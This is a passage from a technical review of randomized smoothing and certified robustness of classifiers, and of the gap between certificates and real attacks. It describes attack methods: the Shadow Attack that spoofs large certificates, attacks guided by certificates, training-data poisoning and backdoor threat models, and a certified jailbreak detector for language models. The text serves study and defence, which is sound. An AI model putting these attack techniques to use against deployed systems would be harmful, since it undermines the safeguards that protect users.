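For those 53%, the certified radius is at least half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. For the other 47%, the test doesn't show whether this is true. The attack had the logarithm inside the average, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledged was not the attacker's real objective, so a better attack would probably have succeeded more often.

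Salman and colleagues ran their stronger attack on Cohen's CIFAR-10 models, with 20 steps and up to 128 copies. They plotted the results without listing them, but they report that their own certified accuracies were higher than the accuracy of Cohen's models under attack. That accuracy must therefore lie between two published certified accuracies, both from 2019 and both for the best model at each radius:

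| ℓ2 radius | Cohen's models, certified | SmoothAdv models, certified | Largest possible gap for Cohen's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 12 points |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 15 points |
| 1 | 22% | 38% | 16 points |
| 1.5 | 13% | 29% | 16 points |
| 2 | 7% | 18% | 11 points |

At radius 0.5, the attack left Cohen's best model with an accuracy between 43% and 58%. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is modest in percentage points but could be large in relative terms. At radius 2, accuracy under attack could be more than twice the certified figure.

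The same comparison proves that the SmoothAdv models are more robust than Cohen's at these radii. The certified accuracy of the SmoothAdv models, a lower bound on their robust accuracy, exceeds the accuracy of Cohen's models under attack, which is an upper bound on theirs, so stronger attacks cannot reverse the ranking. Cohen and colleagues had earlier compared their smoothed classifiers with an undefended network in the same way. The undefended network's accuracy under DeepFool attack was substantially lower than the smoothed classifiers' certified accuracy.

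Maho and colleagues report a much larger gap. They ran three black-box attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries per attack, and the attacker saw only the predicted label. The average perturbation was at least 30 times the certified radius.

Such a gap could mean that the certificate greatly understates the classifier's robustness, or that the attacks missed much closer adversarial examples. The second explanation is better supported here. One of the classifiers Maho and colleagues tested was a noise-trained ResNet-50 with σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues attacked the same kind of classifier with access to the gradient, and their fairly crude attack fooled half of the certified images within 2R.

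All three attacks did worse, finding only larger perturbations, when the classifier voted over fewer copies. Each locates the boundary by binary search, and a vote over few copies gives inconsistent answers there. HopSkipJump sometimes crashed because every noisy version of its supposed boundary point received the same label. RayS, which depends less on exact boundary points, was less affected. Maho and colleagues conclude that a small sample is enough for a practical defence. But a smaller sample does not move the boundary of the underlying classifier, and an attacker could repeat queries to average out the randomness, as attackers have done against other randomised defences.

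### Where the gap comes from

Four distances describe the situation for one image:

- C is the radius that CERTIFY returns.
- R is the radius that the theorem would give if pA were known exactly.
- r is the true distance to the nearest image on which the smoothed classifier answers differently.
- D is the distance at which an attack succeeded.

Unless the certificate is one of the rare false ones, C ≤ R ≤ r ≤ D. Here C is the certified radius computed from samples, R is the radius the theorem would give if the class probabilities were known exactly, r is the distance to the smoothed classifier's nearest adversarial example, and D is the distance to the adversarial example the attack found. C can be smaller than R because the probabilities are estimated from a finite sample. R can be smaller than r because the theorem assumes the worst classifier consistent with those probabilities, and D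 can be larger than r because the attack may miss the nearest adversarial example.

Sampling shrinks the certified radius only slightly unless the vote is nearly unanimous or nearly tied, but the worst-case assumption can shrink it a lot even when the vote is neither. In the worst case, all the errors lie beyond one flat boundary, so a single perturbation moves every noisy copy towards it. In a real network, the errors may lie in many directions. Suppose a two-class base classifier returns A unless the image has moved more than 3.07σ along any one of 100 perpendicular directions. Noise then causes an error 10% of the time. A single flat boundary at 1.28σ would give the same error rate, so the theorem certifies a radius of 1.28σ. But a perturbation towards one of the 100 boundaries does little to bring the copies closer to the other 99. The certificate is therefore correct, but the smoothed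 classifier changes its answer only at about 2.9σ, more than twice the certified radius.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes the gap partly to this lack of information about the base classifier. It derives a new certified radius by assuming that the base classifier is Lipschitz continuous, which limits its slope. This limit can rule out the worst case in the original proof, where the classifier jumps from class A to another class at the boundary. A useful limit is hard to obtain because, as Cohen and colleagues note, bounds on the slope of a whole network tend to be very loose for expressive networks.

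An experiment could separate the three causes. More samples would narrow the range for R. Researchers could measure what the attack misses by running it on smoothed classifiers whose true r is known, such as a linear classifier or the one with 100 boundaries. This would calibrate the attack but might underestimate what it misses on a real network, which may be harder to search.

On the real network, the researcher could record how A's share of the vote changes along the most damaging perturbation found. If the theorem's worst case applied, A's share after a distance s would be Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ). In the example with 100 boundaries, this formula gives 50% at 1.28σ, but A's actual share is still about 85% under the most damaging perturbation of that length. A slower fall than the formula predicts would suggest the certificate is pessimistic, although a more damaging direction might still exist.

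Running CERTIFY on the attacked image would also tighten the upper bound on r, the distance from the original image to the nearest adversarial example. If the attacked image lies at distance D from the original and has a certified radius of R′ for the wrong class, every image within R′ of it also fools the smoothed classifier, so r is at most D − R′. For example, if the original has a certified radius of C = 0.32, and D = 0.9 and R′ = 0.3, r must lie between 0.32 and 0.6. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, use the certified radius around an adversarial example to measure an attack's strength.

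Dimitrov and colleagues build regions that a verifier has proved to contain only adversarial examples for the base network. They report that these regions are significantly more effective against smoothing than the individual attacks used to construct them. One would expect this, because a smoothed classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and noise easily moves copies away from an isolated adversarial example.

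### Comparison with adversarial training

On CIFAR-10, the best smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 65.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the best adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests scored 59.53% against AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The higher figure does not show that smoothing has overtaken adversarial training, because the two figures cover different sets of perturbations. The ℓ2 ball includes a change of 127 levels to one coordinate, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, and the ℓ∞ cube includes changes with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ball's radius.

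A fair comparison needs a certificate that covers the whole cube. The best models of Salman and colleagues have a certified accuracy of 25% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, which is just large enough. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this gives:

| Classifier | Evidence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv with extra data (2019) | Certificate | At least 25% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network (2017) | AutoAttack (2020) | At most 44.04% |
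| Best adversarially trained network in Croce and Hein's tests | AutoAttack (2020) | At most 59.53% |

The smoothed classifier's accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack would lie between 25% and its clean accuracy. The table therefore shows how much more accuracy can be claimed without a proof, but not which classifier is more robust. The comparison also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because the certified ball includes many perturbations that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot use.

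To settle this question in ℓ2, a researcher would train two networks of the same design, one adversarially for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and the other for smoothing. Strong attacks would give an upper bound on each network's robust accuracy, and the certificate would give a lower bound for the smoothed one.

Salman and colleagues found that using an adversarially trained network as the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy at every radius than SmoothAdv did.

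### When the system votes over few copies

The certificate describes an ideal classifier that uses the exact vote shares. A deployed system votes over n noisy copies of an image, so it can give different answers to the same image near the decision boundary. Maho and colleagues therefore define an image as adversarial at level P if the deployed system's answer to it differs from the ideal classifier's answer to the original image with probability at least P.

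An attacker who wants a reliable result has to go a little past the ideal boundary. With two classes and n = 100, a majority vote is wrong 80% of the time once the wrong class has a true share of about 55%. Reaching that share requires an extra distance of only 0.12σ in the theorem's worst case. Maho and colleagues also found that requiring a success rate of 80% increased the perturbations only slightly.

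An attacker who needs only one success can get it with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius. Suppose pA is 0.9 and the perturbation is 90% as long as the radius. In the worst case, A still has 55% of the true vote, so the certificate is correct, but a majority vote over 100 noisy copies returns the other class about 13% of the time. If the attacker can submit the image 20 times and the system draws new noise each time, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 94%.

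PREDICT avoids most of these errors by abstaining on close votes, but the abstentions affect the measured gap. Salman and colleagues count an abstention under attack as a failure, so accuracy under attack depends on how many copies the classifier uses as well as how many the attacker uses. With few votes, accuracy under attack could fall below the certified accuracy without any certificate being false. A test of the certificate should therefore use enough votes to make abstentions rare and count them separately from wrong labels.

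### Recent claims about the gap

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose HyCAS, a network that adds randomness inside its layers and limits how much each layer can magnify a change. They claim that it narrows the gap between certified and empirical robustness, with gains of up to about 7.3% in certified accuracy and 3.1% in accuracy under attack. But the certificates cover changes measured in ℓ2 and the attacks use changes measured in ℓ∞, so these results don't show how large the gap is for a single threat model.

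The certified comparison also seems to contain a serious error. These are the ImageNet results at σ = 0.5:

| ℓ2 radius | Standard smoothing, from Cohen and colleagues | Standard smoothing, from Dhar and colleagues | HyCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 36.8% | 53.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 0% | 41.1% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 0% | 32.7% |

Dhar and colleagues list 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% for standard smoothing at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These match Cohen's figures for radii twice as large, so someone probably entered them in the wrong columns. With Cohen's original figures, HyCAS's advantage at radius 1 falls from 41 points to about 4. Diffusion denoising reached 54.3% at that radius in 2022, although it used extra data.

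The proof also has a problem. Dhar and colleagues argue that each block of the network is 2-Lipschitz and that a stack of these blocks is also 2-Lipschitz. The second claim does not follow from the first, because two blocks can magnify a change fourfold and ten can magnify it 1,024-fold. Their certificate divides the gap between the two largest logits by 4, but without a further constraint, a stack of ten blocks would require division by 2,048. The HyCAS results also include certificates at radius 2 with σ = 0.25. That radius is 8σ, more than twice what an ordinary vote over 100,000 copies can certify, so those entries cannot come from the standard procedure.

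*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds that accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by up to 30 points, and attributes the gap to certifying with only 200 samples. A sample that small does limit the radius, to 1.83σ at the usual α of 0.001. But the attack was a weak test, because it used examples built against a different model. The gap also looks larger than it is because accuracy under attack excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack, while certified accuracy counts all inputs.

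The study sets the ℓ∞ budget equal to the ℓ2 radius and describes the comparison as only a consistency check. It cannot test whether the certificates are sound, because an ℓ∞ cube contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. A strong enough ℓ∞ attack could therefore reduce accuracy below the certified accuracy even if every ℓ2 certificate were correct.

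## What can an attacker do that the certificate does not rule out?

A certificate guarantees a constant answer but not a correct one, as Rosenfeld (2020) points out in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*. It applies only within its radius, so an attacker can make a larger change that people still overlook, such as a faint shadow, or a change that no small ball around the input contains, such as a sticker. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can also shrink the certified radius.

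### A constant answer can be wrong

A classifier that ignores the image can still receive certificates, as the constant classifier did earlier. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which the classifier returns one particular class 75% of the time, so every image gets a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5. If there are ten equally common classes, 90% of those certificates are for wrong answers.

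The certification procedure can certify a wrong prediction. Certified accuracy excludes such certificates, but a deployed system can't exclude them because it has no correct labels to check against. The ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.5, for example, fails on 43% of clean images.

### Clean images and received images

Researchers usually certify clean test images, but a deployed system receives images that an attacker may already have changed. The certificate is still useful there because distance is symmetric. Suppose the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the system certifies the image it receives at a radius of 0.6. The clean original is within 0.5 of the received image, so it lies inside the certified ball. Any attack has therefore left the label unchanged, although the system still cannot detect whether one occurred.

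In the standard use of a certificate, as Zargarbashi and colleagues describe it, the system accepts an answer if the received image has a large enough radius and otherwise abstains. This rule protects fewer images than certified accuracy suggests. Moving an image by a distance s can reduce its certified radius by up to s, because of the slope limit behind the smoothing theorem. If the required radius is 0.5, a clean image with a radius of 0.6 may have a radius of only 0.1 after an attack of size 0.5, and the system would then reject a correct answer. The clean image must have a radius of at least 1 to guarantee acceptance after this attack.

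If a system using Cohen's ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.5 accepts every answer, at least 46% of its answers are correct under any attack of size 0.5. If it accepts only answers with a radius of at least 0.5 on the received image, the share of images guaranteed an answer that is both accepted and correct falls to 37%, the certified accuracy at radius 1, leaving aside sampling error. In return, every accepted answer is the one the clean image would have received.

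Both calculations assume that the attacker stays within the budget. The system can't check this, because it never has the original image.

### Spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, built an attack that exceeds the budget and aims for a large certificate on the wrong answer. Their Shadow Attack replaces the usual limit on the size of the perturbation with penalties on the features that make a change conspicuous. For a wrong class t, it looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

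average loss for class t over noisy copies of x + δ + λ₁C(δ) + λ₂TV(δ) + λ₃D(δ)

The weights λ set the strength of each penalty. C grows with the average change in each colour channel. TV, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation, so penalising it favours smooth changes. D grows when the red, green and blue values change by different amounts, so the attack lightens or darkens the image without altering its colours much. The attacker repeats the search for other wrong classes and keeps the best result.

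A smooth change to an image can be large in ℓ2 norm and still look natural. Darkening every pixel value of a 224 × 224 image by 0.05, about 13 intensity levels, is a perturbation of ℓ2 length 19, whereas the largest certified radius in the ImageNet results above was 3.

Because the attack averages the loss over 400 noisy copies, it moves the image to a place where nearly all of the copies get the wrong label, which is exactly what produces a large radius. Against smoothed classifiers, the version that could change the three colour channels separately found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier did not abstain. A version restricted to grey perturbations succeeded 98.5% of the time. These are the average certified radii:

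| Benchmark | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their adversarial examples have larger certified radii on average than natural images. This is true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true only at the lowest noise level, and by a small margin. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, so trying more might produce larger radii.

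These certificates are all true. If an attacked image has a radius of 0.35, every image within 0.35 of it gets the same wrong label, and the clean original is further away. But the results show that a large radius does not indicate that an image is genuine. Cullen and colleagues describe the idea that adversarial examples tend to have small radii, because they lie close to a boundary, as a heuristic without theoretical support. The heuristic fails on CIFAR-10 when the attacker optimises for a large radius.

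Certificates can also help an attacker who wants a small perturbation. If an image has a certified radius of 0.6, the attacker has no reason to search within that distance. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) uses this information to choose its steps. The paper reports that this attack produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median perturbation by more than 10%. The paper recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, but this would not stop a white-box attacker, who can run the certification procedure themselves.

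### When the true label changes inside the ball

A certificate can also cover changes that should alter the classifier's answer. If a small change turns a 3 into a 5, a certificate that covers this change guarantees that the classifier gets one of the two images wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call an input an invariance adversarial example when its true label has changed but the classifier's answer has not.

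The researchers made these examples from MNIST digits. For each test digit, a program searched for the training image of a different class that came closest after small rotations and shifts, then moved the digit towards it within the budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

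With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, people changed their labels for 21% of the digits altered by the program and 26% of those altered by hand. At a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

The network tested on these digits has a proof, based on interval bounds rather than smoothing, that at least 87% of its test predictions are correct and stay constant within a budget of 0.4. It kept the original label for 96% of the automated examples, as the proof would suggest. But it agreed with people on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones. These are almost exactly the shares of digits on which the attack had failed to change the label people gave. The proof is correct, but it only covers agreement with the original image's label, which was no longer right for the digits that people now read differently.

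Robust training made this problem worse. On the automated examples that changed people's labels at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network's labels matched people's 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained network's never did. This comparison used only about 20 examples, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks with increasing budgets. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained this way for large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

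MNIST is unusual because networks can be made robust to changes large enough to turn one digit into another. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an ℓ2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using 22. Both changes are more than six times the largest certified radius reported above. Smaller changes may be enough to replace the object in other images, especially if the object is small, but current ImageNet certificates are much more likely to cover too little than too much.

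A better measure of distance would solve the problem only if it matched people's judgements perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program that had one could label any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

### Stickers and other patches

A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Turning a 5 × 5 block of a colour image from black to white changes 75 coordinates by 1 each, which is an ℓ2 distance of 8.7. Gaussian smoothing can't certify a radius that large at any of the usual noise levels, so patch attacks like this one need a different certificate.

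Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replace the noise with blanking. For an image 32 pixels wide, their band smoothing works as follows:

1. Keep a vertical band 4 pixels wide, blank out everything else, and classify what remains.
2. Repeat this for all 32 positions of the band, letting it wrap round at the edge of the image.
3. Return the class with the most votes.

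Suppose the attacker puts a patch 5 pixels wide on columns 10 to 14. The patch touches only the bands that start at columns 7 to 14, which is 8 of the 32. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. At worst, the attacker moves all 8 votes from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A lead of more than 16 votes is therefore safe wherever the patch is and whatever it looks like. A vote of 26 to 6 can fall to 18 to 14 at worst, while a vote of 24 to 8 can become a tie, which the tie-breaking rule then decides.

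Because there are only 32 bands, the system can classify all of them instead of estimating the vote from a sample, so the certificate has no error rate. The base network may abstain on a band with too little information, or vote for several classes.

Keeping neighbouring pixels together is essential. A band contains 128 of the image's 1,024 pixels. If the system kept 128 random pixels instead, about 97% of the selections would include at least one pixel from the patch, compared with 25% of the bands. An earlier defence against scattered changes chooses pixels at random, and Levine and Feizi found that it gave poor certificates against patches.

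They compared their method with an earlier certified defence against patches, which uses interval bounds. The table gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Benchmark | Patch | Interval bounds | Levine and Feizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 × 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet | 42 × 42 | – | 13.9% (44.6%) |

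The ImageNet figure is low, but the best uncertified defence of the time also fell to 14% accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy was higher than the certified defence's, at 71%. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that classifying so many bands takes a lot of computation, and that a later version based on vision transformers needed less computation and improved certified accuracy with little loss of clean accuracy.

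The certificate holds only for patches of a given size and number. *Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against several patches at once, argues that such assumptions often fail in practice, for example in medical images with irregular artefacts. Two separate 5-pixel patches can touch 16 of the 32 bands, so a safe lead would have to exceed 32 votes, which is impossible if each band casts one vote. Band smoothing gives no protection against a faint change to the whole image, because that touches every band.

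### Rotations and brightness

Cullen and colleagues point out that certificates based on ℓp norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. A small rotation moves every edge in the picture, so many pixels change a lot even though the content stays the same.

Rosenfeld observes that the theory of smoothing applies to any function and any kind of change, as long as the noise suits the change. Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose the system draws one random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, adds it to every pixel value in the image, and takes a vote over many such draws. If an attacker brightens the whole image by b, this in effect shifts the random number's mean from 0 to b, which is the original smoothing problem in one dimension. With two classes and a pA of 0.9, the answer stays the same for any brightness change smaller than 0.1 × 1.28 = 0.128, or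 about 33 intensity levels, if no pixel has to be clipped. On a 224 × 224 image, a change of that size has an ℓ2 length of about 50.

The same argument works for angles. If the system rotates the image by a random angle with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a pA of 0.9 certifies rotations of up to 12.8 degrees. But the argument requires two successive rotations to equal a single rotation by the sum of their angles. For a pixel image, this is only approximately true, because the system must estimate new pixel values after each rotation. A sound certificate must also allow for that error.

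These radii are much larger than those for arbitrary perturbations because the attacker controls only one number. The brightness certificate therefore does not cover a shadow over half the image, and the rotation certificate does not cover a rotation combined with small changes to individual pixels.

### Edits to text

An attacker who edits text replaces, inserts or deletes whole words, so an ℓ2 ball is not a natural limit. The random blanking method that works poorly against patches is better suited to scattered word changes. Levine and Feizi give its formula for pixels, and the formula also applies to words. If the classifier keeps k of the n words at random and the attacker has replaced ρ of them, the chance that it keeps at least one replaced word is

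Δ = 1 − C(n − ρ, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The attacker can affect only those selections, so the answer is safe if the leading class has more than ½ + Δ of the vote. For a text of 100 words, with 10 kept and 3 replaced, Δ is 0.27, and the leading class needs more than 77% of the vote.

This certificate covers every replacement of up to three words, including those that reverse the meaning. If the attacker changes "the film was good" to "the film was bad", a certified sentiment classifier must give both texts the same label. The redrawn digits have the same problem, but it is more serious in text because changing one word can reverse the meaning.

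Insertions and deletions need separate treatment because they shift the remaining words. It also matters which text the system certifies. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that if an attacker inserts words, recovering the original means deleting them, so the system has to certify the received text against deletions. For example, suppose an attacker may insert up to 3 tokens (words or parts of words) into a prompt, and the resulting prompt has 100 tokens. There are 166,750 ways to delete one to three of them, and one of these restores the original. A system could check them all, but the number grows very quickly with the number of insertions. Cullen and colleagues mention work on certificates for edit distance, which counts such changes, but describe the field as still heavily weighted towards classifiers and ℓp norms.

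Some certificates for language systems do not cover text edits. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers it was trained to refuse. The detector turns the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and computes a score that is positive for toxic text and negative for safe text. The method calculates the range of possible scores if every number in the embeddings moved by up to δ, and issues a certificate if the whole range is on the correct side of zero. The method is deterministic and does not use smoothing.

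A person who types a prompt can't change its embeddings by arbitrary small amounts. Replacing a word swaps its embedding for another word's, and the certificate covers this only if no number in the embedding changes by more than δ. Inserting a word makes the sequence longer, which the certificate doesn't cover. The certified share of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how many rewordings the detector would catch.

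### Poisoned training data

The certificates described so far apply to a fixed network. An attacker who can alter the training data can produce a network with smaller certified radii.

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, did this by altering the training images of one class while leaving their labels correct. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.03 on CIFAR-10, or about 8 levels, so the images still looked normal. The attack solves two problems, one inside the other:

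minimise over u: R(θ*), where θ* minimises the training loss on the clean data plus u

Here u is the set of altered images, θ* is the network trained on them, and R is that network's average certified radius for the chosen class. The inner problem is the victim's robust training. An older attack designed for ordinary training reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on the chosen class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but reduced the accuracy of a network trained with Gaussian noise only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

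These are the results of the new attack on CIFAR-10's "ship" class with σ = 0.25. The "correct" columns give the share of ships that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly:

| Training | Average radius, clean data | Average radius, poisoned data | Correct, clean data | Correct, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| MACER | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
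| SmoothAdv | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

Mehra and colleagues say that the attack reduces the average radius by more than 30%, but their main tables show this in only 11 of 15 settings. In the other four, all on MNIST, the reduction was 25% to 27%. Images altered to attack one training method also worked against the others. They did not try ImageNet because it would have required too much computation.

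The smaller certificates accurately reflect the poisoned network's lower robustness. With Gaussian augmentation, the average distance at which PGD could fool the smoothed classifier on ships fell from 1.75 to 0.13, so the decision boundary had moved closer to those images. Measuring certified accuracy separately for each class, on trustworthy test images, would reveal this loss of robustness.

### What a poisoning certificate promises

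A separate kind of certificate bounds the effect of poisoning. Rosenfeld's version treats the process from training the classifier to labelling one test input as a single function whose input includes the training labels. It then smooths this function by randomly flipping each training label with probability q.

Training thousands of networks on different noisy labels would be too expensive, so Rosenfeld uses a network trained beforehand to turn the images into features and fits only a linear classifier on top. With two classes, the prediction then depends on a weighted sum of the training labels, and a standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, limits the probability that noisy labels give the other answer. Call this limit p. No sampling is necessary, so the certificate has no error rate. In the form given by *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against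 Label Poisoning* (2026), the prediction is safe against r flipped labels if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q)))

With p = 0.01, this gives 4 flips at q = 0.3 and 80 flips at q = 0.45. Choosing q involves the same trade-off as choosing σ.

Rosenfeld tested the method on telling 1s from 7s in MNIST. An undefended network did worse than chance when an attacker had flipped 4% of the training labels, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%.

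The guarantee is again that the attack does not change the prediction, so a wrong prediction would also have been wrong without the attack. Rosenfeld argues that this is the right guarantee for sensitive decisions such as loans or parole, where it matters that nobody has tampered with the data to force a particular result.

Rose and Oprea (2026) say in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* that a more common approach is to train many models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting. If each example belongs to only one of 100 parts, altering 10 examples in place can change at most 10 votes, so it cannot overturn a lead of more than 20. The calculation is the same as for bands and patches.

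Rose and Oprea give a single certificate against an attacker limited in four ways: how many training examples it may alter, how far it may move the features of each, how far it may change each label, and how far it may move the test input. Because the attacker may change the test input as well as the training data, the threat model includes backdoors, in which the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger and then puts the trigger in the test input. The attacker may not add or remove training examples, so the threat model excludes an attack that only adds new files to a dataset.

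### How real attackers work

A certificate matters for security only if attackers would otherwise make the changes it covers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples.

They then examined phishing pages, which imitate trusted websites to steal passwords. A security company gave them data from a working detector based on deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages they analysed were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found techniques that attackers have used for decades.

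The database could miss real cases because few victims would recognise an adversarial example as the cause of a failure. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would exclude an attacker who had used gradients to make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about attackers on network intrusion detection systems, but cites their work instead of adding new cases.

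In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Facebook's spam filter has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks such as repeated queries. An attacker has to get past every layer, so fooling one network may not be enough.

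A certificate covers every change within its radius, whether or not the attacker uses gradients to find it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could replace gradient-guided search with random trial and error. The kind of change matters more. A phisher who redesigns a page alters far more than an ℓ2 certificate covers, and has no reason to keep the page close to any particular original.

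### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide "more security theater than actual security". They note that certificates do not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones, and that each covers only one kind of change. They add that a company that hears the word "guarantee" may decide it needs no other protection. Users can also learn little from a radius of 2 unless they know whether other genuine inputs lie that close, and published comparisons rarely give enough detail about how much computation each method needs for a practitioner to choose one.

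They consider the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept that it improves security somewhat, but expect the false confidence it creates to outweigh that benefit. They give no example of an organisation misled in this way, and acknowledge that academics have little access to real organisations' risk procedures, so their claim about users is a plausible prediction rather than a finding.

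The case for a partial guarantee is strongest when something other than the certificate limits the attacker. If an attacker can only add weak interference to a sensor's signal, and engineers can measure the maximum strength of that interference, a certificate at that radius rules out every such attack, including ones not yet invented, which measuring accuracy under attack can't do. If nothing keeps the attacker inside the radius, the certificate only means that a successful attack needs a larger change, and the Shadow Attack shows that a larger change isn't necessarily easier to notice.

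Cullen and colleagues cite NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001:2022. Both treat managing AI systems as a continuous process of monitoring and assessing many kinds of risk, which requires more than a single test. Cullen and colleagues believe that a small organisation might satisfy an auditor simply by recording its certificates, but that those records would not show whether its attackers have to stay within the certified radius.
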